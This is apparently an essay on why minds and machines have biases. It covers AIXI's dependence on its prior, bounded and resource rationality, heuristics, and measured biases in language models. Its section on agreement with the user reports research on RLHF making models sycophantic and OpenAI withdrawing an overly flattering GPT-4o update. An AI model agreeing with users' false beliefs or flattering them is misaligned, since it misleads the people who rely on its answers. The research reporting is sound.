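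This seriously undermines the claim that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence with ordinary weights, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the weights are chosen to suit it. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. Similarly, the intelligence scale can rank agents only relative to a choice of weights.

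Attempts to define a natural prior have failed, which weakens the defence that nobody would choose a dogmatic one, though Leike and Hutter agree that a dogmatic prior is unnatural. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that takes a random action in a small fraction of its steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, its performance eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best possible from whatever situation it is then in. Neither AIXI nor any other agent that never acts at random has this guarantee.

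The qualification "from wherever it then finds itself" matters because an agent in an inescapable trap may be doing as well as anyone could there. Leike and Hutter warn that one of the exploring agents has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which a human operator forces the agent to try many different actions. That would rid the agent of a false fear of hell, but if the danger were real, a single forced action would be ruinous. Safe exploration therefore requires the agent or its operator to be roughly right about which mistakes are reversible.

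### Reading goals from behaviour

Consistency constrains an agent's goals as little as it constrains its prior. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be very good at it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to establish what it wants. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all its biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

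Three of these combinations fit every agent. The agent may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other. It may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by its own standards, and want the opposite of what it does. Or it may want nothing and just behave that way. Watching the agent for longer doesn't show which combination is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

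When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but that doesn't rule out the absurd interpretations here. They are among the simplest, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour alone. A sensible interpretation has to include many details of the agent's biases, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish an interpretation from its mirror image, in which the goals and the planner are both reversed. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible interpretation is complex without proving it, and their results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The basic theorem doesn't depend on the complexity claim or the choice of language.

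People do recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. An observer who accepts such assumptions can call the chess player incompetent. Without them, any behaviour counts as rational for some goal, including the equal-sequence agent's habit of selling tickets at a loss. Calling an agent instrumentally irrational therefore always requires a claim about its goals that has some support besides its behaviour.

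### Is the coin agent irrational?

Subjective Bayesians, including de Finetti, hold that any coherent prior is permissible. On this view, the agent that considers all sequences equally likely has an unusual opinion about coins but has made no error. Some defend this view by comparing probability to deductive logic. Logic determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept, and the axioms of probability likewise don't determine which coherent prior to hold. This is a fair description of the axioms, but the agent still loses just as much, and it is useful to call an agent irrational when it keeps losing in a way that its own evidence could have prevented.

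Objective Bayesians want priors to be free from bias as well as coherent. Their traditional tool is the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities when the evidence gives no reason to favour any of them. But the equal-sequence agent follows this principle exactly, and so does the Laplace agent, which is indifferent between values of p instead of between sequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we spread our belief evenly over lengths, the probability that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, it is 1/5. A third approach, which uses a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, gives 1/2.

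Objective Bayesians can reply that at least one of these judgements of evenness must be mistaken, but they then need a way to find out which. Carnap admitted that only the consequences of his own measure, not its definition, could justify it. Judging a prior by its consequences seems right for the coin too. The equal-sequence prior is flawed because an agent who has it can't learn, and we can see this without settling which prior is best.

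Some Bayesians therefore require that, if evidence kept accumulating, an agent would eventually become confident of the true hypothesis, whichever it was. This requirement rules out the equal-sequence agent but allows some very slow learners. For example, an agent could begin as if it had already seen a million tails. After 1,000 heads, it would give the next head a probability of about 0.001, and it would need about a million heads to reach 1/2.

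Another answer from subjective Bayesians is that shared evidence will bring different opinions together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. It applies when neither agent gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible with positive probability, including claims about the entire infinite sequence of observations. Each agent must then be certain that the two agents' forecasts will converge as they see more of the same evidence. An agent whose prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses meets the condition with respect to the truth if one of those hypotheses is true and has a weight above zero. Kim and Lee rely on this "grain of truth" in their own proof.

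The two coin agents fail the condition. The equal-sequence agent is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at exactly 1/2 in the long run, while the Laplace agent gives that claim a probability of zero, because 1/2 is a single point in a continuous range. Their forecasts move further apart with every head. The dogmatic AIXI doesn't benefit from the theorem either, because it never collects the evidence it would need to share. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the agents are certain they will converge, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. Its proof also extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many alternatives, a step de Finetti rejected. The theorem is therefore reassuring about people whose opinions already overlap, but it doesn't show that evidence will correct an agent that has ruled out the truth.

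### Consistent but not intelligent

A coherent agent could learn quickly about everything except coins, because the axioms do not require its priors on different subjects to be alike. It might be capable in general and still lose heavily whenever it bet on a coin. The equal-sequence agent has a much more general fault, because it never learns anything from experience if it treats all its observations as it treats the flips.

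Legg and Hutter's crude learning program, which keeps a table of past rewards, would easily outperform the equal-sequence agent. If both earn a reward for each correct guess about the two-headed coin, the program soon learns that guessing heads earns rewards. It then guesses heads nine times in ten and guesses at random otherwise, so it is right about 95% of the time. The equal-sequence agent has no reason to prefer either guess, and if it breaks ties at random, it is right half the time. It is perfectly consistent and quite unreasonable, but it is not intelligent, so it doesn't show whether an intelligent agent could be as unreasonable.

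## Why minds have biases and whether a designed mind needs them

An agent without useful built-in preferences cannot learn from experience, just as the equal-sequence agent could not learn from its coin flips. A designer might hope to give a machine the preferences that help people learn and leave out those that cause errors. Whether that is possible depends on why people have biases.

### The argument for a less biased machine

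Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, traces some human biases to limited computing power and to assumptions that fail in the modern world. People asked how much a company will grow in the next five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and overlook reasons the growth might stop. Other biases come from treating every mind as a human one. People think of God in human terms even when experimenters tell them not to. People may also have evolved to hold beliefs for their social benefits. For example, someone who overrates his chances of success will find it easier to recruit allies.

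A human mind copied into software might edit out its biases, Sotala suggests, while an artificial mind built on other principles might never have them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar claim in 2012, that programmers could write many kinds of machine mind to be far more rational than people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human biases come from limited computing power, false assumptions, the habit of modelling other minds on our own, and social motives.
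2. A designed mind need not share these causes.
3. Nothing else would give a designed mind biases that are just as harmful.
4. A designed mind could therefore be much less biased than a human one.

Sotala's list of causes is plausible, though probably incomplete. The link with computing power has some support, since people who do well on intelligence tests are less prone to certain biases, such as overconfidence. The social explanation is more speculative. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* describes a theory that groups biases differently. It attributes anchoring and several other biases to overweighting existing beliefs, and neglect of background proportions, as in the engineer experiment, to overweighting vivid new evidence. If this is right, any mind that combines old beliefs with new evidence could make both mistakes, whether it evolved or was designed.

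A designed mind probably wouldn't escape all these causes, either. Its computing power would also be limited, though less tightly. It might not assume that people think as it does, but Sotala accepts that it might start without any good model of people. Social motives are the easiest cause to leave out, as long as nobody trains the machine to win approval. Sotala was also thinking of minds very unlike ours, whereas language models learn from human writing and can pick up human biases from it.

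The third premise is the weakest. GPT-4 had trouble with the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters, and nothing on the human list matches that failure. Sotala expects digital minds to correct their faults by rewriting themselves, but he says this depends on how easy they are to understand and modify. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers in a language model one by one, and changing them to remove a single fault is difficult. Sotala also argues that specialised mental modules work much better than general-purpose ones, because a system that isn't predisposed to process information in the right way will have too many possibilities to consider. A module that suits one kind of problem will tend to go wrong on others, so a mind made of such modules would have biases by design.

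The conclusion is still true in a weak sense, because some possible machine surely has smaller biases than people do. But what programmers could write is little evidence about the machines developers actually train, and it doesn't show that any machine could manage without shortcuts.

### Why finite minds need shortcuts

Even checking that its beliefs are consistent can take an agent too much computation to be practical. For example, 140 logically independent beliefs have 2¹⁴⁰ possible combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which takes the example from Cherniak. Each extra belief doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more beliefs in the same time.

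A cleverer method might avoid checking every combination. Computer scientists study this possibility with a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies them all.

Exact Bayesian inference is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose a fair coin settles whether each of the n variables is true. The probability that the formula comes out true is then:

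$$P(\text{formula true})=\frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^{n}}$$

An agent that can calculate this probability exactly can also solve 3-SAT by checking whether the probability is above zero. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring (2012)* says that exact inference is intractable in all but the simplest models and that minds and machines therefore have to approximate it.

The strength of this conclusion depends on what we assume about 3-SAT. If P differs from NP, no method solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and the same holds for exact inference. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, though nobody has proved it, and hardness results that rest on this assumption have not been overturned.

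Other results relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October 2026. It held that the time needed for the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with n. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag used it in 2010 to argue that exact inference can be fast only when the connections between variables are sparse in a precise sense. That argument and others that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, which is what computing the probability above requires.

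The refutation doesn't make exact inference easy. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would be far shorter than 2ⁿ but would still outgrow every fixed power of n, so P could still differ from NP. The refutation also makes no practical difference so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

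All these results concern the hardest cases. Programs solve many large 3-SAT problems that come up in practice, because those problems have a structure that makes them easier. A mind might likewise reason exactly about some subjects and need shortcuts only for others.

Needing shortcuts is also different from needing biases. An agent that can't calculate a probability exactly might estimate it from a few random samples, which makes its answers noisy but right on average. To show that a finite mind should accept some bias, we need a standard for comparing shortcuts.

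### Choosing the best program

Herbert Simon proposed looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which he called satisficing. A house-hunter who satisfices decides what would be acceptable and buys the first house that meets that standard. Simon left the wider idea of bounded rationality loosely defined. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, mentions a letter in which Simon explained that he kept it vague to encourage people to think about alternatives. But a vague definition isn't enough to determine whether a particular bias is worth having.

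Bounded optimality is more precise because its standard is the program that would do best on the agent's hardware. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program could choose the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but its clock would run out long before it finished. No program plays perfectly under tournament rules, but at least one must have the best expected results, and that program is bounded optimal.

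Their numerical example has three procedures for making a decision. A quick one takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, a slower one takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for one worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing. The expected value of running each procedure alone is:

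| Procedure | Chance of finishing in time | Value of the answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Running several procedures in a row can't beat 0.25 here. A bounded-optimal agent may therefore never use the procedure that gives the best answers. Judged only by its answers, it could have done better, but its avoidable loss is zero.

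An agent could instead work out how long to think before each decision, but this would also take time and might be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by optimising the agent's program in advance. A designer can do some of this optimising for an AI, and evolution and learning may have done it for people.

Psychologists have applied the same idea to human thought under the name resource rationality. The subtitle of Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describes human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In the version that Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, sets out, the agent chooses the computation c that maximises:

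$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)]-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here a is an action, x is its outcome and u(x) is the outcome's value to the agent. The agent arrives at the probabilities p_c by doing the computation c. Thinking longer can improve these probabilities, but past some point the improvement doesn't justify the extra computation.

### Anchoring as the price of time

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known anchoring experiment, a wheel of fortune produced a number. The subjects first decided whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Subjects who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates, even though they could all see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

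*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard computer method, to model how the mind makes estimates. The estimate starts at the anchor, and each step proposes a small random change. The estimate moves to the new value if that value is more probable given what the person knows, and moves to a less probable value only some of the time, such as half the time for a value half as probable. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but after only a few the estimate is still, on average, too close to the anchor.

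A simplified calculation shows why it can be best to stop early. Suppose that an anchor is typically 64 units from the estimate that a person would reach with unlimited time. Each step halves the remaining gap on average. A unit of error costs 1 and each step costs 3 in time. If we ignore random scatter, the costs are:

| Steps taken | Remaining bias | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
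| 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 | 19 |

The person does best to stop after four steps, with an estimate still 4 units too close to the anchor. A fifth step would remove only 2 units of error but take effort equivalent to 3. If each step took effort equivalent to 10 units, it would be best to stop after two steps and accept a bias of 16. If each step took the original effort but errors mattered twice as much, a fifth step would be worth taking, and the bias would fall to 2.

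The person can't see how large the gap is, or she could go straight to the answer. So she has to choose a number of steps that works well for problems of that kind. Four steps always leave a sixteenth of the gap, so an anchor 128 units from the answer would leave a bias of 8 units.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in two experiments. As it predicts, people adjusted their estimates less when they were penalized for taking time and more when they were penalized for errors. This happened whether the experimenter supplied the anchor or people thought of it themselves.

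Other evidence fits this explanation less well. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that grogginess after waking in the night did not make anchoring stronger, even though a tired mind should find each step harder and stop sooner. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct relation between anchoring and measures of cognitive ability.

The calculation also doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. One reasonable answer is that the numbers people mention in ordinary conversation are usually relevant, so starting from them is a good habit that misleads people in the experiment. If so, the bias comes partly from false assumptions, as Sotala suggested, and not only from limited time.

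Resource rationality can also explain some exaggerated fears. Griffiths gives the example of someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by imagining a few possible outcomes. If she imagined outcomes as often as they really occur, she would need to imagine 38 games for a 99.9% chance of including at least one death. A better way to decide quickly is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. If dying is a thousand times as bad as surviving is good, about 99.5% of the imagined games will end in death. She then makes the right choice almost at once, but greatly overestimates the risk if she judges probabilities by what comes to mind. The bias is useful here because it reduces variance.

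Resource rationality could make almost any mistake look optimal if we were free to invent how much time and effort thinking takes, so it is important to run experiments that vary them. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat while knowing that it is bad for them, Griffiths agreed that not all poor choices come from limited computation.

In the anchoring calculation, if the penalty for each step were 0.003 instead of 3, a designed mind would do best to take 14 steps, and the bias would fall to about 0.004. A fast enough machine could therefore almost eliminate this kind of anchoring without reasoning any better. But it would still have to stop somewhere, and on much harder problems it might have to stop as early as people do.

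### When ignoring information helps

Even unlimited computing power would not remove the need for shortcuts. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that simple rules can beat complex methods because they ignore information. One such rule, take-the-best, can guess which of two cities has more people. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, one at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a clue favours one city, the rule chooses that city and ignores the rest of the clues.

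The researchers compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Across 20 studies on subjects from biology to economics, take-the-best was on average more accurate than regression at predicting new cases, although it required looking up only 2.4 clues on average, against 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Tallying, which counts the clues on each side and gives them equal weight, also predicted new cases better than regression. Regression fitted the cases it was built from better than either rule, but partly by fitting accidents in the data that did not recur.

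Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this through bias and variance. They invented a place whose temperature follows a known curve through the year, a polynomial of degree 3, and took 30 noisy readings from it. A polynomial of degree 2 is too simple to match the true curve, so it stays biased even when averaged over many sets of readings. A polynomial of degree 10 can match the curve, so it lacks this bias, but it also fits the noise in each set. The degree 2 polynomial predicted temperatures more accurately despite its bias.

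Bias in this statistical sense need not resemble any bias on the human list. The argument also doesn't show that ignoring clues is always best. A Bayesian agent could use all of them without being misled by the noise if its prior made wildly bending curves improbable. But this prior would itself be an inductive bias that served the same purpose as the simple rule, and it would still have to suit the agent's environment.

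Simple rules can fail when the environment doesn't suit them. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested take-the-best in two artificial environments against a version of the same rule that allowed for overlap between clues. The simpler version did better when all the clues were closely related to the answer, but worse when the clues were unrelated to each other. The amount of data also matters, because variance usually shrinks with more examples, while the bias of an overly simple method remains.

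*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered (2011)* disputes their separate claim that most people use such rules. Their argument about the rules' accuracy doesn't depend on how many people use them, and it also applies to machines. When data are scarce, a machine needs assumptions that go beyond the data, and those assumptions will mislead it in some environments.

### Different limits, different biases

Griffiths argues that limits on time, computation and communication gave human intelligence its character. People have less than a million hours of experience to learn from, so they need strong inductive biases to learn from a few examples. They have one brain each, so they break large problems into smaller ones. They can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to build on what others have learnt.

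Machines can face very different limits from people. Developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Saying that many words without a break would take a person more than 5,000 years. A system with so much data has less need for strong inductive biases. Developers can also copy what one machine has learnt into another. This copies its mistakes as well as its skills, so thousands of machines may share an error that would have varied among people.

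The Rubik's cube shows how much difference computing power can make. Computer searches were used to show that every starting position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves because they need methods that a person can remember and carry out, and these fit in a short booklet. A machine with the whole table would avoid the extra moves, but it couldn't use the table to solve any other puzzle.

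Griffiths derives broad features of human thought from these limits, not a list of biases. The claim that different limits will produce different biases goes further, but it has some support. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model of learning that updates its beliefs by drawing samples. When the model draws too few, it becomes biased, and the kind of bias depends on the task. If each new estimate starts from the model's last belief, the model tends to repeat its previous prediction. If the starting point comes from outside, the model shows anchoring.

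A designed mind can avoid a particular human bias if it has plenty of the time, data or computing power that people lack, but it will have to economise elsewhere, and its errors will depend on where. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that has to gather its own data and make decisions with little power, while messages from Earth arrive slowly and carry little information.

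## How training and architecture shape a language model's biases

Resource limits explain only some of a machine's errors. A language model also acquires biases from its training and architecture. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists three root causes of these biases: biased reasoning in the human writing a model learns from, features of its network, and feedback from people who are themselves biased. Training a model to predict text is a fourth cause.

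### Pretraining

Testing a finished model can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or from fine-tuning, because the model has been through both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping the fine-tuning data of two open models. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5-11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The team fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, using a different random seed each time to vary such things as the order of the training examples.

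They then measured 32 biases. Each test compares two versions of a question, only one of which contains something that might cause the bias. In the anchoring test, the model has to state how much it would allocate to some purpose, but in one version it first has to answer whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means a bias in the expected direction, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, a numerical version of its bias profile.

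The team chose these two models because ordinary fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. These biases included belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic, and the certainty effect, overvaluing certain outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
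| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

After swapping the fine-tuning data, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores on valid arguments and most versions of T5 still had positive ones, which suggests that the data didn't cause the difference. Across all 32 biases, models with the same pretraining were also more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data.

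Models with the same pretraining group together only loosely by their biases, though. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which ranges from −1 to 1. Grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028. The average distance between bias vectors was 1.18 within a pretraining group and 1.33 between groups. Changing only the random seed could also move a model's score on a single bias from near zero to much higher.

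"Pretraining" in this experiment covers everything that differed between the two models before fine-tuning, including their architecture. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike, so architecture is probably not the whole explanation. Fine-tuning still contributes to the biases, since the pretrained scores in the table are all close to zero and the large ones appear only after fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to determine the direction of many biases, which fine-tuning then strengthens. The models tested are also small and old, and developers' growing reliance on fine-tuning may have changed how much each stage matters.

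### Copying a bias from a description

Human writing contains both descriptions and examples of biased behaviour. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether a description is enough to make a model behave the same way. They ran four studies on Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The first study used an invented country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt described people as still preferring one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure sum and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure sum was 10, worth exactly as much as the lottery, the model followed the human preference in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure sum only if it was in the popular currency. When the sure sum was only 5, the model still did this in 17% of runs, even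 though taking the sure sum meant giving up half the lottery's value.

In the second study, the prompt reported that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't show which currency they prefer, because 12 is more than 11. Both models still favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before, and in every run GPT-4o inferred in its written answers that people preferred the Tenit.

The third study tested loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the model a description of how people had chosen in an invented experiment, then let it accept or refuse coin tosses that would win it $6 or lose it between $2 and $7. They summarised its choices with a coefficient that is 1 if losses and gains count equally and 2 if losses count double. For GPT-4o the coefficient was about 1.24 when the people described were loss-averse and 1.07 when they were drawn to gains. For Qwen it was 1.74 and about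 0.93. Whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

The fourth study used real research papers on loss aversion. With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09. It rose to 1.79 with the summary of a paper that reported a human average of 1.96, and to 1.52 with that paper's full text. It fell to 1.04 with the summary of a paper that reported 1.07. Qwen's coefficient varied much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. The models copied loss aversion from the papers even though the papers present it as a bias.

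The prompt in the fourth study told the models to use only the information in the paper, so some of the copying may have been instruction-following. That explanation fits the second study less well, because its prompt asked for the model's own preferences. Psychology papers in the training data might have a similar effect, but all four studies tested only descriptions in the prompt. When GPT-4o considered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the described behaviour affected its choices only where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so that neither choice was better on average.

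### Order and position

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and each layer replaces that list with a weighted mixture of the lists for several words. Causal masking limits the mixture to the word itself and the words before it. Without this limit, a model being trained to predict the next word could copy it from the text instead.

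Causal masking, which lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words, gives early words an advantage that grows with each layer. Suppose a text has three words, and each draws equally on all the words available to it. After one layer, each word makes up a third of the last word's representation. The second layer then averages the three words' representations, but the first word already makes up all of the first, half of the second and a third of the third. Its share of the last word's representation is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or about 61%.

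| Layers | Share of first word | Share of second word | Share of third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first word's share of a simplified network's cumulative attention approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the words mean. Real networks don't go that far because they have connections, missing from the simplified network, that carry each word's representation past a layer unchanged. Most also have a positional encoding, a signal of where words stand in the text, and the common kinds give nearby words more weight.

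The same team trained small networks to see whether the advantage appears in practice. Each network received eight labelled items and then a ninth, and had to give the label of the earlier item that matched the ninth. The match was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, but the networks were still more accurate when it came early. Adding layers strengthened this bias, and positional encodings weakened it. Models are also known to find information at the start and end of a text more reliably than in the middle. The networks showed this pattern only when the matches in their training data had been at both ends, so it depends on the data as well as the architecture.

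Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim that order effects and anchoring are unavoidable in models with causal masking, but their proofs support a much weaker claim. The proof about order effects assumes that a model's output depends on position, and concludes that for at least one input, reordering it changes at least one probability. That change could be as small as one part in a billion. The proof about anchoring concludes that an irrelevant number has some effect on the answer, but not that it moves the answer towards that number.

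They also argue that removing order effects completely would require averaging a model's answers over every possible order of its input, which takes over 3.6 million runs for a list of ten items. But a user could sort the list alphabetically first, so that its original order has no effect and one run is enough. Items near the start of the alphabet might still have an unfair advantage, so sorting would make the model consistent without making it unbiased.

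A model also writes its output in order. If a user demands the conclusion first, the model has to write it before any reasoning that might have changed it (*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 2026).

### The pull of probable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested for this bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time.

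GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. When it decoded sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, it was right 51% of the time for likely answers and 13% for unlikely ones. When it reversed the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13 letters, but from a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The 13-letter shift is over 100 times more common online than the 12-letter shift.

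Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen. Suppose a partial decoding leaves two candidate sentences, and the letters favour the right one by 20 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour it by 5 to 1. Someone restoring a damaged letter would be right to reason this way, because what people usually write is relevant evidence. The same reasoning is wrong for a cipher chosen to test decoding, since the rarer sentence is just as likely to be the answer. GPT-4 seems to have relied on a background proportion that didn't apply, while Tversky and Kahneman's subjects ignored one that they should have used.

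Training models to reason has since reduced such errors. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found it substantially more accurate than earlier models on many of the same tasks, though it was still more accurate on likely text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters, another task on which GPT-4 had made errors. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test didn't vary how likely the answers were, so it can't show whether the remaining errors are still more common when the correct answer is unlikely.

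### Agreement with the user

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this process can teach the model to agree with a user's false beliefs, a bias called sycophancy.

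Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the process, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x becomes:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before this training, and agreeing earns 1 point more reward than correcting it. If β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with β at 1, so the danger is greatest where the model was already unsure. If correction earns the extra point instead, the first model's agreement falls from 30% to 14% when β is 1.

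The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or doubt to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned more reward and fell on the others. In this test the reward was higher for correcting the mistake more often than not, so human feedback doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

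People may reward a model for agreeing with a false belief because agreement seems supportive or because they share the belief. Giving such preferences too much weight in training can make a widely used model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

### Overconfidence

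A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise for other levels. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because predicting text well requires giving each possible continuation roughly the right probability. Fine-tuning often makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 percentage points to 22.

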